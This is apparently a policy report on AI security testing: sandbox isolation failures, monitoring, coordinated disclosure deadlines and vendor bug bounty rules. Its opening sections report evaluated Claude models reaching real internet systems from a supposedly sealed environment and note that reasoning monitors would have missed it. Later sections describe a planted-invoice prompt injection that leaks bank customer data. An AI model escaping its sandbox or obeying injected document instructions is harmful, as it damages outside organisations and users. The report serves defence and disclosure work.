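- **A configuration record.** For every run, the firm would keep the date, the version of the environment, the network access in force, the targets, the model and its safeguards, whether the run shared infrastructure with other clients, and a reference to the stored evidence.
- **Notice of faults in shared systems.** The firm would have to warn a client about any serious fault in an environment that the client's tests had used, whoever's test revealed it.
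- **A retrospective right.** The client could require the firm to check its past runs against the faulty configuration and report which ones were affected.

The record would have helped Anthropic, which had to search transcripts for signs of internet access and at first missed a set of them. After finding the fourth incident, the company widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which a first scan selected 9.2 million for closer review. A list from Irregular of every run with an open network would have identified the transcripts that the first search missed. It couldn't have replaced the entire search, because much of the material had nothing to do with Irregular.

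The record has to describe the network's actual state. If Irregular had recorded only its intended settings, it would have listed every affected run as isolated. Software should instead try to reach the internet at the start of each run and save the result. This would also be a safety check, because the run could stop immediately if the connection succeeded.

The retrospective right has limits. The two sides could disagree about which faults are serious enough to report, and a firm can't map old runs if it has deleted the logs. Clients often want their evidence destroyed soon after a test, so the firm would need to keep the configuration record longer than the transcripts. The right would probably help smaller clients most. OpenAI got its warning within two days, but a less important client might wait longer if its contract didn't require the firm to warn it.

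### Checking and watching the environment

Irregular plans to recheck its environments before each run, partly because someone could register a domain that matches an invented name at any time. It could avoid most of that work by using names that end in ".test", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them. However, a clever model might take such names as a sign that the exercise isn't real. Checking isolation matters more than checking names, because a name clash would do far less harm if the network were closed.

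Anthropic now asks outside partners to verify isolation before every evaluation. They should have the model try to escape under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sealed environment. They should also confirm that the challenge has a solution, because a model that can't reach its target tends to look elsewhere. In two of Anthropic's first three incidents, Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target before it turned to a real one. Prompts should forbid internet use rather than state that the model has no access. If that statement is false, the model has a reason to treat whatever it finds as part of the exercise.

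These checks take time, and Irregular's usual turnaround is two or three days. Some of the affected runs at Anthropic each lasted more than 30 hours. Lahav blamed time pressure for the original error. Developers waiting to release a model presumably create much of that pressure, so they could reasonably be expected to allow an extra day for the checks.

Monitoring is the main protection if a check fails. Irregular argues that this is difficult because legitimate tests are full of behaviour that ordinary security tools flag as an attack. Justin Elze, of the consultancy TrustedSec, told The Record that Irregular should have solved this before it sold the service. The problem looks manageable for a sealed environment, at least, because a monitor can check for traffic leaving the network instead of judging whether an attack is legitimate. Anthropic's tests of monitors that read the model's reasoning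 give a good reason to prefer this kind of evidence. Those monitors would have missed the company's most worrying incident, because Claude's reasoning led them, too, to treat the environment as simulated.

Monitoring is more necessary when a model is deliberately given internet access. Irregular and the AI Security Institute both argue that some tests require this access because real attackers use the internet. Anthropic allows no access by default, but makes exceptions if it and the laboratory can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond the agreed targets.

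The people who monitor the network should also be separate from those who configured it, or the same misunderstanding can undermine both the configuration and the monitoring. Irregular is setting up an internal team to challenge its own assumptions, which is a start. Anthropic has gone further for its own incidents by giving METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts and staff for an investigation of at least eight weeks. But this investigation covers only one client's past incidents and does not provide ongoing oversight of Irregular, which served all four clients.

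Anthropic can enforce its rules because a laboratory that rejects them risks losing access to its unreleased models, whereas the practices US agencies published on 16 October 2026 are voluntary. Contracts between a developer and a laboratory also do not directly protect the organisations whose systems the models entered. Those organisations had not agreed to any test, and at least two learned of the break-ins only because Anthropic contacted them. The duty to give notice would therefore have to cover outsiders as well as clients, with an agreed person responsible for notifying them.

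## How a finding goes from tester to vendor to the public

The bank's testers found the leak on the fourth day and phoned the bank. But the application vendor has sold the same assistant to other banks, whose customers will also stay exposed until somebody tells the vendor and the vendor fixes the product.

### The steps from discovery to publication

Two international standards describe the vendor's part. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how the vendor deals with outsiders, from receiving a report to publishing an advisory, which tells users about a vulnerability and its remedy. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the internal work in between, when staff check the report, develop a remedy and release it. Neither standard sets a deadline for publication, so finders set their own.

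The finder first repeats the attack, because a vendor can't easily fix a flaw it can't reproduce. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers flaws OpenAI finds in other organisations' software, requires a security engineer to check each report before it goes out, including those that began with an AI system. A typical report gives the impact, the affected versions and the steps to reproduce the flaw. A report on the bank's leak should also give the success rate. If the invoice triggers the leak one time in 50, a vendor that tries it twice will probably see nothing and close the case.

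The report then has to reach someone who can fix the problem. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, writes directly to whoever is responsible for the fix, for reasons set out in Google Project Zero (2019). For the leak, that is the application vendor. In paid testing, it isn't obvious who should contact the vendor. CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists the finder and the reporter as separate roles. Here the firm is the finder, but the bank may prefer to report the leak itself.

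Some vendors are hard to reach. Under Pen Test Partners' *Vulnerability disclosure policy*, the firm repeats an unanswered message after seven days. After 30 days it tries every contact it can find, and it may ask journalists for help. The *Responsible disclosure policy* of SplxAI, a red-teaming firm now called SPLX, requires the firm to try to set up encrypted email with the vendor. If the vendor doesn't respond within seven days, the firm sends the description unencrypted, which risks interception but gives the vendor a chance to fix the flaw.

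An acknowledgement confirms only that the vendor received the report. In triage, the vendor's staff reproduce the fault, check whether someone else has already reported it, and decide how urgent it is. If they conclude that it isn't a vulnerability or that they won't fix it, Project Zero publishes the details with its own assessment of the vendor's answer. This seems fair, because a vendor that denies there is a security problem has little reason to ask for secrecy.

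The finder should test the remedy, whether it is a repair or a stopgap, because Project Zero has seen first patches that were incomplete or introduced a new vulnerability. If the vendor runs the assistant on its own servers, one change can protect every bank. Otherwise the repair may have to pass through several companies. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, describes an "upstream patch gap," in which the maker of a component has a fix but the companies that build the component into their products have not yet shipped it. To narrow this gap, Project Zero began a trial in which, within a week of reporting a flaw, it announces that it has done so, without giving the details.

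Advisories usually credit the finder, which can be software. Under OpenAI's policy, the credit line names Aardvark, the company's AI agent for finding vulnerabilities.

Publication often has two stages, a short advisory when the fix is ready and the technical details later. For flaws its Claude models find in open-source software, Anthropic has added an earlier stage in which it posts a hash of each finding, a string of characters computed from the details that doesn't reveal them. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that they match. A testing firm bound by a confidentiality clause could use the same method to prove what it knew, but proving when it knew would require reliable evidence of when the hash first appeared in public.

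### Who is allowed to disclose

If the application vendor had hired the testers itself, the testing firm would report to the vendor, and the contract would normally let the vendor decide whether anyone else heard about the leak. The two reports on WhatsApp's message summaries are public because Meta agreed. Keeping a finding secret does little harm if the fault was on the vendor's own servers and nobody had exploited it, but it does more harm if customers run their own copies, because they won't know that they urgently need an update. The testing firm has the most influence before it signs the contract, when it can ask for a clause that obliges the vendor to publish an advisory whenever customers have to act.

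The bank's test is harder, because the client and the vendor are different organisations. The bank's confidentiality clause may cover everything the testers learn, including faults in products that the bank doesn't own. Testing firms have different policies for this situation:

- **Client first, then vendor.** Under Pentest's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, the firm tells the client about a significant vulnerability within 24 hours where feasible. If the fault is in someone else's component, it then coordinates with the client on telling the vendor.
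- **Both at once.** Bishop Fox's *Responsible disclosure policy* promises to notify vendors and clients immediately.
- **Vendor, whatever the source.** Security Risk Advisors' *Disclosure Policy* promises to notify the vendor of flaws found through the firm's research "and/or services".
- **Contract decides.** River Loop Security's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* covers only flaws found outside confidential client work. Mindgard's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* leaves client work to the terms agreed with each customer.

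The last approach does the least for other banks but is the most candid, because a policy on a firm's website doesn't override a contract the firm has signed. If the bank's contract forbids disclosure to third parties, the firm needs the bank's consent before it can notify a vendor, even if it has promised to notify vendors immediately.

The bank may leave other customers unwarned even if it doesn't want to hide anything. It can turn off uploads, launch without them and lose interest in the flaw. It may also worry that an advisory will tell criminals where to look, or embarrass it in front of its regulator. Even if it does tell the application vendor, the vendor might change only this bank's settings. A better contract would let the firm report any third-party flaw to the vendor after, say, five working days, leaving out the bank's name and data. The vendor might guess who commissioned the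 test, but that matters much less than leaving every other bank exposed.

Some firms warn their own customers before the public. VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives vendors 120 days to fix a flaw or publish an advisory, and allows VulnCheck to give its customers the details in the meantime so that they can defend themselves. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports early, even with affected organisations, because it has seen such arrangements lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about who gets included.

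Financial regulators have objected to similar exclusivity in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners early use of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is good at finding vulnerabilities. According to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, regulators had privately pressed for wider sharing of the findings because the programme left out most financial supervisors. Anthropic then loosened its rules on sharing them.

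A firm has the most freedom to publish flaws it finds in its own research. No client can stop it, although the law and the vendor's terms still apply. HiddenLayer publishes such work on its *Innovation Hub*, including its finding that a flaw in ChatGPT Sites left email-derived identifiers in public logs.

When the vendor didn't hire the tester, a case can still end long before any disclosure deadline. Positive Security found a flaw in its own bank's chatbot as a customer, and the bank announced a fix two days after the report.

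### What testing firms promise vendors

Trail of Bits' *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* follows the "90+30" pattern that Project Zero used from 2021 until November 2026. The vendor has 90 days to release a patch, and the firm publishes the details 30 days after the patch appears. HiddenLayer's *Responsible disclosure policy* has a shorter deadline. The table compares both policies with those of three other firms, and also draws on Bishop Fox's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.

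| Firm | Deadline | Extension | Silent vendor | Flaw already under attack | Publication of details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | 90 days after notice | 14 days, if a patch will be ready by then | Publishes at 90 days | May publish early | 30 days after a timely patch |
| HiddenLayer | 60 days after discovery | 30 days in special circumstances | Publishes after 45 days | May publish early, after trying to reach the vendor | At the deadline, or earlier by agreement |
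| Bishop Fox | 90 days | Only in extreme circumstances | Tells CERT/CC after 15 days | Supports publication after 7 days without a patch or advisory | At the deadline, or when a fix appears |
| Mindgard | 90 days in one clause, 30 in another | Usually up to 30 days, renewable | At least three attempts over 30 days or more, then possibly a coordinator | May issue limited guidance early | Includes guidance on reproducing the flaw |
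| SplxAI | 90 days | Case by case, if the vendor is working on a fix | Four contacts by day 30, publishes at 90 | No separate rule | Full report as soon as a patch appears |

HiddenLayer counts its disclosure deadline from the day it discovers a flaw or receives a report of one. If its researchers take four weeks to write their report, the vendor has only about a month left. HiddenLayer asks people who find flaws in its own products to give it at least 90 days' notice before telling anyone else, which is more time than it gives other vendors.

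Mindgard's policy contradicts itself. It commits the firm to a 90-day deadline but also to publication 30 days after the first report. A vendor planning a complicated repair would have to ask which period applies.

The firms also disagree about how soon to publish once a patch exists. SplxAI publishes its full report immediately, depthfirst promises in *Our Approach to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* to wait 14 days, and Trail of Bits waits 30. Waiting gives customers time to install the patch, but it helps only if attackers can't work out the flaw from the patch.

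### OpenAI, Anthropic and Project Zero

AI developers now find far more flaws in other people's software than any testing firm could report by hand. Their disclosure policies vary more than the testing firms' do.

OpenAI sets no disclosure deadline. It normally publishes only with the consent of the vendor or open-source maintainer. It can publish without consent if attackers are using the flaw, if the vendor is unreachable or isn't acting diligently, if the law requires it, or if it considers publication essential to protect people. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that the company expected its models to find more bugs, and more complicated ones, which might need closer collaboration and more time to fix. OpenAI wrote this in June 2025, before the surge in AI-found vulnerabilities in 2026.

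Anthropic, by contrast, will shorten its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for critical and high-severity flaws and to 45 for all others, starting with reports sent on 1 January 2027, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension if the vendor asks for one and is making progress. After a patch appears, Anthropic generally waits 30 days before publishing full technical details. It plans to negotiate a separate timetable for critical infrastructure and for faults in internet standards, which take longer to repair.

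Project Zero announced its new policy, "Full X", on 13 November 2026. It now discloses bugs 90 days after reporting them, whether or not a fix exists, with no extra month for users to install the patch. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). The team has also abolished its 14-day grace period.

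Suppose each of the three finds the same high-severity flaw in an open-source program that reads uploaded documents, and reports it on 1 March 2027.

| What happens | OpenAI | Anthropic | Project Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maintainer releases a patch on 15 March | Publishes when the maintainer agrees | May publish some details with the patch, and full technical details around 14 April | Publishes on 30 April |
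| The patch takes until 20 April | Publishes when the maintainer agrees | Publishes on 31 March, or 14 April with an extension, and gives full technical details around 20 May | Publishes on 30 April |
| The maintainer never answers | May publish without consent, on no fixed date | Seeks a coordinator's help from 16 March and publishes on 31 March | Publishes on 30 April |
| Attackers are already using the flaw | May publish without consent | Aims for 8 March, or 15 March with an extension | Follows Google's separate seven-day rule, so 8 March |

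Anthropic's deadline is shorter in 2027, but Project Zero may still publish the technical details first. If the patch takes until 20 April, Project Zero publishes its account ten days later and Anthropic publishes its full account a month later. If the vendor patches quickly, Anthropic publishes first. By March 2028, Project Zero's period will also be 30 days. If the vendor had no patch, a testing firm that kept to Trail of Bits' current policy would give it until 30 May.

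Anthropic and Project Zero also disagree about severity. Anthropic gives less serious flaws more time, while Project Zero argues that severity affects the harm to users but not the chance that an attacker finds the flaw (Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*). Project Zero can use a single deadline because it reports only flaws it considers substantial. Anthropic reports many minor ones, so its ranking helps maintainers decide what to fix first. A weakness of Anthropic's policy is that it generally accepts the maintainer's view when the two disagree about severity. A maintainer who rates the flaw as medium could move the date from 31 March to 15 April.

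It's also unclear how many of Anthropic's findings the new deadlines cover. They don't apply to AI findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from its free scanning service for open-source projects. Anthropic hasn't said which deadline those findings follow (Zorz, 2026, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*).

### The case for shorter deadlines

The old deadlines were based on the assumption that a flaw would probably stay secret while the vendor worked on a fix. Anthropic and Project Zero argue that AI has made this unlikely, because if one model can find a bug, other people's models can too.

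There is some evidence that different people are finding the same or similar flaws at around the same time. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a security researcher, Himanshu Anand, who reported a flaw that let anyone buy from an online store without paying. He was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. In another case, a researcher agreed on a five-day embargo with the makers of several versions of Linux so they could prepare patches together, but other people found and published the same class of flaw within hours. Google's *Expanding Transparency* puts duplicate reports to the company's bug bounty at 15 times the 2023 level. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because duplicates would rise with the total number of reports even if the rate of duplication stayed the same.

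The benefit of a shorter deadline depends on how often other people find the same bug. Suppose they find it at random times, with a 20% chance that at least one does so within 90 days. The chance within 30 days is then 1 − 0.8^(1/3), or about 7%. If the 90-day chance is 99%, the 30-day chance is still about 78%, so a shorter deadline alone offers little protection against the bugs that are easiest to find.

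These numbers also depend on the vendor repairing the flaw by day 30. If the repair still takes 90 days, early publication raises the chance that an attacker knows about the flaw from modest to nearly certain for the last 60 days. Users can sometimes protect themselves in the meantime by changing a setting or turning off a feature. The argument for a 30-day deadline therefore depends mostly on whether it makes vendors work faster.

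Project Zero's history suggests that deadlines make vendors fix flaws faster. Before it adopted them, vendors took over six months to fix many of the flaws its researchers reported, and never fixed some. One vendor later became 40% faster over seven years. Of 1,927 flaws reported since February 2015, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and 238 in the 14-day grace period, and missed the deadline for 60. This is the team's own account and has no comparison group, but it is hard to explain so many fixes in those last two weeks unless vendors were working to the deadline. About one flaw in eight needed the grace period, which Project Zero has now abolished.

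But AI has weakened an older argument for deadlines. Project Zero used to argue that publishing a few unfixed flaws did little harm, because turning a report into a reliable attack took a lot of skill and money. It now takes much less. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits* describes an Anthropic experiment in which Mythos Preview produced eight working exploits in about 12 hours from 18 security patches for part of the Firefox browser. If a model can do this from a patch, a detailed report on an unfixed flaw is probably more useful to attackers now than it was in 2019.

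The same experiment supports Project Zero's decision to stop waiting after a patch before publishing details. The first exploit was ready within an hour of the patch appearing in Firefox's public code, 18 days before users got the repaired browser. Withholding a written explanation for another month would not have stopped that attacker, and defenders could have used the explanation to check whether they were exposed. Anthropic's own staff measured this, so it is a little odd that the company still plans to wait 30 days. Waiting can still help, because a patch doesn't explain everything and some attackers won't study it, but it now delays attackers less than it used to.

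### Whether maintainers can keep up

The main objection is that finding flaws has become easy, while repairing them still requires human work. The figures below all concern ordinary software, most of it open source, so they don't measure how quickly vendors repair AI products.

The research group Epoch AI counted about 1,500 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity reported by 21 organisations in June 2026, more than three and a half times the previous monthly record, according to The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs*. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* reports that VulnCheck counted 100,000 vulnerabilities of all kinds by November, over twice the total for 2025.

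In June, the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found 1,596 reported vulnerabilities on Anthropic's public dashboard, of which maintainers had patched 97. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 across 680 projects, and maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 and patched 629. The patched share roughly doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number without a known patch tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Recent reports lower the share because maintainers have had little time to act on them, and some projects may have fixed flaws without Anthropic noticing, but vulnerabilities were still being patched far more slowly than they were reported.

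Natalie Silvanovich, a security engineer at Project Zero, replied to critics that volunteer projects had fixed every bug her team reported to them in 2026 in under 30 days, except one that took 31. The two sets of figures are compatible because Project Zero sends a modest number of carefully prepared reports about serious flaws, whereas Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without a check by an outside firm. A volunteer who can deal with one excellent report in a month may not be able to handle 40 reports of mixed quality.

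A volunteer maintainer who can repair two flaws a week will finish about eight in 30 days. If 40 reports arrive together, the last repair comes after 20 weeks, so the volume matters more than whether the deadline is 30 or 90 days. Anthropic agrees on a pace with maintainers before it sends a large batch, and it includes a suggested patch where it can. These sensible measures apply only to Anthropic's own reports, and the same maintainer may also receive reports from OpenAI, Google, testing firms and individuals who subscribe to a good model. The lead developer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, said the project's rate of security reports had doubled in a year.

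Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, expects maintainers to burn out and give up. Vendors told Project Zero that a harsh deadline could lead them to fix bugs the team reported before more severe ones that had no deadline. This problem shrinks if every finder sets a deadline, but a maintainer with too many reports will miss some of the deadlines.

Companies with money are better able than volunteers to fix the flaws that testers report. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by Mythos Preview in one version of Firefox (The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*). To help volunteers, the Atlantic Council wants AI developers to pay for more of the repair work and limit how much they report. In March 2026, seven technology companies put up $12.5 million in grants for maintainers, a small sum compared with what they spend on models.

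Testing firms earn money from reviewing findings, a step that is part of the bottleneck in disclosure. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to reproduce its models' findings, judge their severity and write reports for maintainers. By 2 November, the models had produced 37,966 candidates. The firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and judged 6,009 to be real, but only 1,862 of them had reached maintainers by this route. Some of the rest may be duplicates. Anthropic blames limited capacity for much of the delay, and its disclosure deadline doesn't start until a report goes out. The people who could fix a confirmed flaw can therefore go months without knowing about it. Shortening the deadline from 90 days to 30 doesn't reduce that wait.

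Thirty days looks reasonable for most serious flaws at a company like the application vendor, which has paid engineers and controls its own servers. It is much harder to defend for a volunteer handling dozens of reports at once, unless the finder also limits how many it sends and helps with the repairs.

### Deadlines for model behaviour that has no complete fix

People who set disclosure deadlines usually assume that the vendor can finish the repair. The application vendor can cut off account access, but the model vendor may never completely stop its model from following instructions in a stranger's document. Retraining can lower the attack's success rate, and the next version may raise it again.

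Mindgard's policy is unusual in directly addressing what counts as a remedy. Under the policy, a vendor may fix a flaw without changing the model itself, by adding a filter, strengthening the system prompt or changing how the assistant retrieves documents. Mindgard judges a remedy by how well it withstands attack, and one that fails when the attack is simply reworded may not count. A vendor that needs to retrain the model can get more time if it protects users in the meantime.

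If the publication date depends on whether the vendor's fix is robust, the testers and the vendor need to define "robust" with a number. Suppose an attack using a planted invoice worked 40% of the time before the vendor added a filter and works 1% of the time afterwards. The vendor will call this fixed, but the testers will reply that a criminal can send 100 invoices and expect about one to work. Without an agreed threshold, they could argue for months about when to publish.

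Even for ordinary software, Project Zero now publishes on the same day whether or not a flaw is fixed, though it still records whether it was. Silvanovich explains that this lets the team describe how users are protected without making a yes-or-no judgement that has consequences for the vendor. This reasoning suits language models even better than the software she had in mind.

Publishing a jailbreak may do more lasting damage than publishing a software flaw. The danger from a published software flaw falls as people install the patch, but a jailbreak with no complete fix may stay useful for as long as the model is in service, and it may work on other companies' models too. However, secrecy keeps buyers from learning about a problem they can often act on without the model vendor. Another bank could turn off uploads the same afternoon it learned of the leak.

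It would make more sense to set a fixed date for publishing a warning and treat the working attack separately. The warning would cover the type of attack, the affected products, the permissions that make it dangerous, the measured success rate and the steps customers can take. The finder could withhold the attack's exact text while it still works well. To stop the vendor from doing nothing and keeping the text secret forever, the finder could set a date for a retest and publish the new success rate, whatever the result.

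If the firm reported the bank's leak on 1 March 2027 under a 30-day rule, the application vendor would have until 31 March to separate uploaded documents from account records. A standard deadline suits this repair because it is routine. On 31 March, the other banks would also learn that the model behind their assistant still sometimes follows instructions in strangers' documents, and how often. They could then decide what else the model should be allowed to access.

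## What AI vendors accept, reward and protect

The bank's testers had a contract. A customer who found the same leak by accident would have to rely on whatever guidance the application vendor had published for outsiders, such as where to send a report, which problems count, and whether the vendor promises not to sue. More than a third of AI vendors have published no such guidance.

### What 264 vendors put in writing

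That figure comes from *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), by Piao, Woods and Li at the University of Edinburgh. They sampled companies from nine categories of AI products listed by Gartner, a market research firm, including model providers, coding assistants and data science platforms, and counted each company once. They left out companies that only put a chatbot on their website, so the bank wouldn't qualify but its application vendor might.

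The team looked for a vulnerability disclosure policy from each of the 264 vendors by checking bug bounty platforms, search engines, the vendor's site and its security.txt file, which lists security contacts. They found no channel for reports at 96 vendors, or 36%. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% had a policy for accepting reports but paid nothing, and the remaining 21 vendors gave only a contact address. Only 8% of model providers had no channel, compared with 68% of data science platforms.

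Of the vendors, 48 (18%) mentioned AI risks. The team split those vendors' text about AI into 422 passages. Two researchers separately coded 100 passages and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.82). One of the two then coded the rest. The table shows how often the policies accepted each type of weakness they mentioned.

| Type of weakness | Accepted / mentioned | Share accepted |
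|---|---|---|
| Breaches of the surrounding system, such as unauthorised access to data | 29 of 32 | 91% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Data poisoning | 6 of 7 | 86% |
| Adversarial examples | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| Inference attacks (working out what was in the training data) | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| Information disclosure through unexpected behaviour | 7 of 9 | 78% |
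| Prompt injection | 10 of 14 | 71% |
| Data leakage from the model | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 of 22 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 of 11 | 27% |
| Hallucinations (false outputs) | 1 of 7 | 14% |

These percentages are easy to misread because each is based on so few vendors. If one more of the 11 vendors accepted jailbreaks, the rate would rise from 27% to 36%. The 71% for prompt injection covers only vendors that mention it, and about 250 of the 264 don't. The paper's introduction gives 17% for hallucinations, but its counts give 14%. The row for harmful or insecure output is the hardest to interpret because it combines offensive text with output that another program handles unsafely. Unsafe handling is an ordinary security fault, like the one Positive Security found in its bank's chatbot.

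Vendors usually accept a weakness if their policy defines it by the damage to security, and often reject it if the policy defines it by what the model wrote. So a customer who reports the bank's leak as unauthorised access to account data will probably get further than one who reports that the assistant ignored its instructions, though both describe the same event.

Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles:

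- **Proactive (46 vendors).** Nine, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, actively encourage AI reports and explain what they want. Another 29, such as Apple and Nvidia, add AI to their existing lists with little explanation. Eight, including OpenAI, send AI problems to a separate channel that pays nothing.
- **Silent (115 vendors).** These accept reports but don't mention AI. For 49 of them, the bounty platform's form lets a finder select an AI weakness anyway, with no assurance that the vendor will accept it.
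- **Restrictive (103 vendors).** Seven explicitly refuse AI reports. The other 96 are the vendors with no channel.

"Restrictive" is a poor label for the last group, since a young company that has never thought about outside reports hasn't refused any. The numbers are also slightly inconsistent, because the proactive vendors and the seven that refuse AI reports total 53, but the paper counts only 48 vendors that mention AI.

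Of 33 bounty programs with public prices for AI flaws, most (20) pay their ordinary rates, nine pay more than they do for most comparable flaws, and four pay less.

The team also compared archived copies of the policies and found 205 changes involving AI. The first was in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product, and most came after ChatGPT's release. The paper says that Asana, which makes project management software, added prompt injection to its policy in 2020 (March in one place, June in another). That date looks wrong, because it is two years before the first known report of the attack to OpenAI.

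### What written policies can't show

A vendor's policy doesn't show how it will handle a report. A vendor may promise a reply in three days even if nobody reads the inbox, and one with no policy may still answer within the hour. The coding company Cursor doesn't mention AI vulnerabilities in its policy but has fixed some, including one that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. The study can't measure how often vendors reply, pay, fix the fault or threaten the finder, and it has no data on private bounties or paid tests. Its 36% figure is best read as the share of vendors that a stranger would struggle to contact.

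In the first year after Google began rewarding reports on generative AI, it received more than 140 and paid out over $50,000, according to *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. About one report in six led a product team to change something, a rate similar to that of Google's other bounties. To judge how Google handled the rest, an outsider would need to know what they described and why Google took no action.

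The policies have also changed since the study ended in August 2025. OpenAI, for instance, now pays for some reports it used to direct to an unpaid form.

### Why vendors exclude jailbreaks and false outputs

A bounty works best when the vendor can confirm a fault, repair it and pay the first person who reported it, which is hard to do with jailbreaks. OpenAI excludes them from its security bounty because model safety problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Google's 2024 reasons for excluding them include the possibility that any model has an infinite number of jailbreaks.

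Duplicates are a related difficulty. If two people send differently worded jailbreaks that exploit the same weakness, it is unclear whether the second deserves a reward. People can earn money by rewording old attacks if the vendor pays for both, but they may stop reporting if it pays for neither. This problem has grown since 2024 because AI can produce the variations and write the reports. Google says the average report to its bounties is now three times as long as in 2023. In October 2026 the company stopped accepting product reports in its open-source bounty after invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed the reviewers (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). That bounty covered ordinary software, where a fault is much easier to confirm than a jailbreak.

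The third reason concerns harm. Google points out that a jailbreak typically affects only the session of the user who wrote it. But in the bank's leak, one person plants the invoice and another person's account data leaks. Piao and colleagues compare jailbreaks to spell-checking, since nobody expects a spell-checker to refuse to correct an abusive letter.

Researchers have mostly responded to Google with a request to "do more". Longpre and Appel want bounties to cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security. Piao and colleagues offer some support for this. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the public incidents involving vendors in their sample, but only 5% of vendors accept reports of such problems. The incident database relies heavily on news stories, so it probably overcounts falsehoods and undercounts unpublicized break-ins. The team asks vendors to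 collect these reports and watch for trends, but not to pay for them.

The argument about a user's own session is the weakest of Google's reasons, because a jailbreak that gives someone instructions for a biological weapon can harm other people. The vendors seem to agree, since they pay for some jailbreaks. OpenAI runs a private programme that offers up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a fixed set of biology safeguards. Anthropic takes applications for a bounty on jailbreaks of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters separate from the model.

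These programmes avoid most of the difficulties. The fixed test defines in advance what counts as harm, and universal methods are rare, so there are fewer duplicate reports. A vendor can also retrain a filter more easily than a whole model. But the vendor chooses which kinds of harm it will pay for and who can take part. Someone who finds that a chatbot gives dangerous advice to suicidal teenagers may only be able to report it through a form that offers no payment.

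The case for excluding false outputs is stronger. Anyone can get a wrong answer from a model in a few minutes, and one example gives the vendor little to repair. Google's staff also say that when they can't reproduce a report, they don't know whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the fault appears only once in a hundred tries. If the report included a measured success rate, they would at least know when to stop trying. The rate would also help vendors assess the exception that deserves payment, a repeatable way to make a product give other people a particular false answer.

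### The programmes of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

Each of the three companies runs several programmes. The table covers the main public ones for AI products, using Anthropic's rules of 7 May 2026. The maximum rewards for both OpenAI bounties come from Quinn's article on the news site DIGIT. For Google, SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes the scope, and TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* gives a higher reward limit for outstanding reports.

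| Programme | Where to report | What it covers | Maximum reward | When the finder may publish | First reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Bugcrowd | Infrastructure and products; model behaviour only if it affects security | $100,000 | When OpenAI authorises it, which it aims to do within 90 days | Aims for 3 business days |
| OpenAI, safety | Bugcrowd | Hijacked agents, exposed company secrets, evasion of account controls; no jailbreaks | $7,500 | Same rules as the security bounty, with additions | No separate promise |
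| Anthropic | HackerOne | Infrastructure and code; no jailbreaks, harmful content or hallucinations | Not stated in the rules | After written confirmation from Anthropic | 3 business days |
| Google, AI products | Google's own site | Security and abuse problems; no prompt injection, jailbreaks or alignment problems | $20,000, or $30,000 for outstanding reports | After reasonable notice | "Promptly", with no number of days |

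None of the three promises a fix by a set date. Under its policy for outside reports about its own products, OpenAI promises to reply within three business days (OpenAI, 2025). SecurityWeek reported the safety bounty's rules.

OpenAI started its safety bounty in March 2026 for problems that don't meet its definition of a vulnerability. A hijacked agent counts if hostile text can make it harm a user or leak the user's data, but OpenAI (2026) requires the attack to work at least half the time. This makes reports easy to check but excludes some serious attacks, such as one that works 2% of the time, which a criminal could try on many people. It would be better to accept a lower rate if the finder supplies enough recorded attempts to prove it.

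The confidentiality rules differ more than the table shows. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing, but its rules don't limit how long it can withhold the written confirmation. From January 2027, it will give other vendors 30 days to fix the worst flaws its models find, but a researcher who finds an equally serious flaw at Anthropic can't hold it to a similar deadline. OpenAI is more consistent, since it normally waits for other vendors' consent too.

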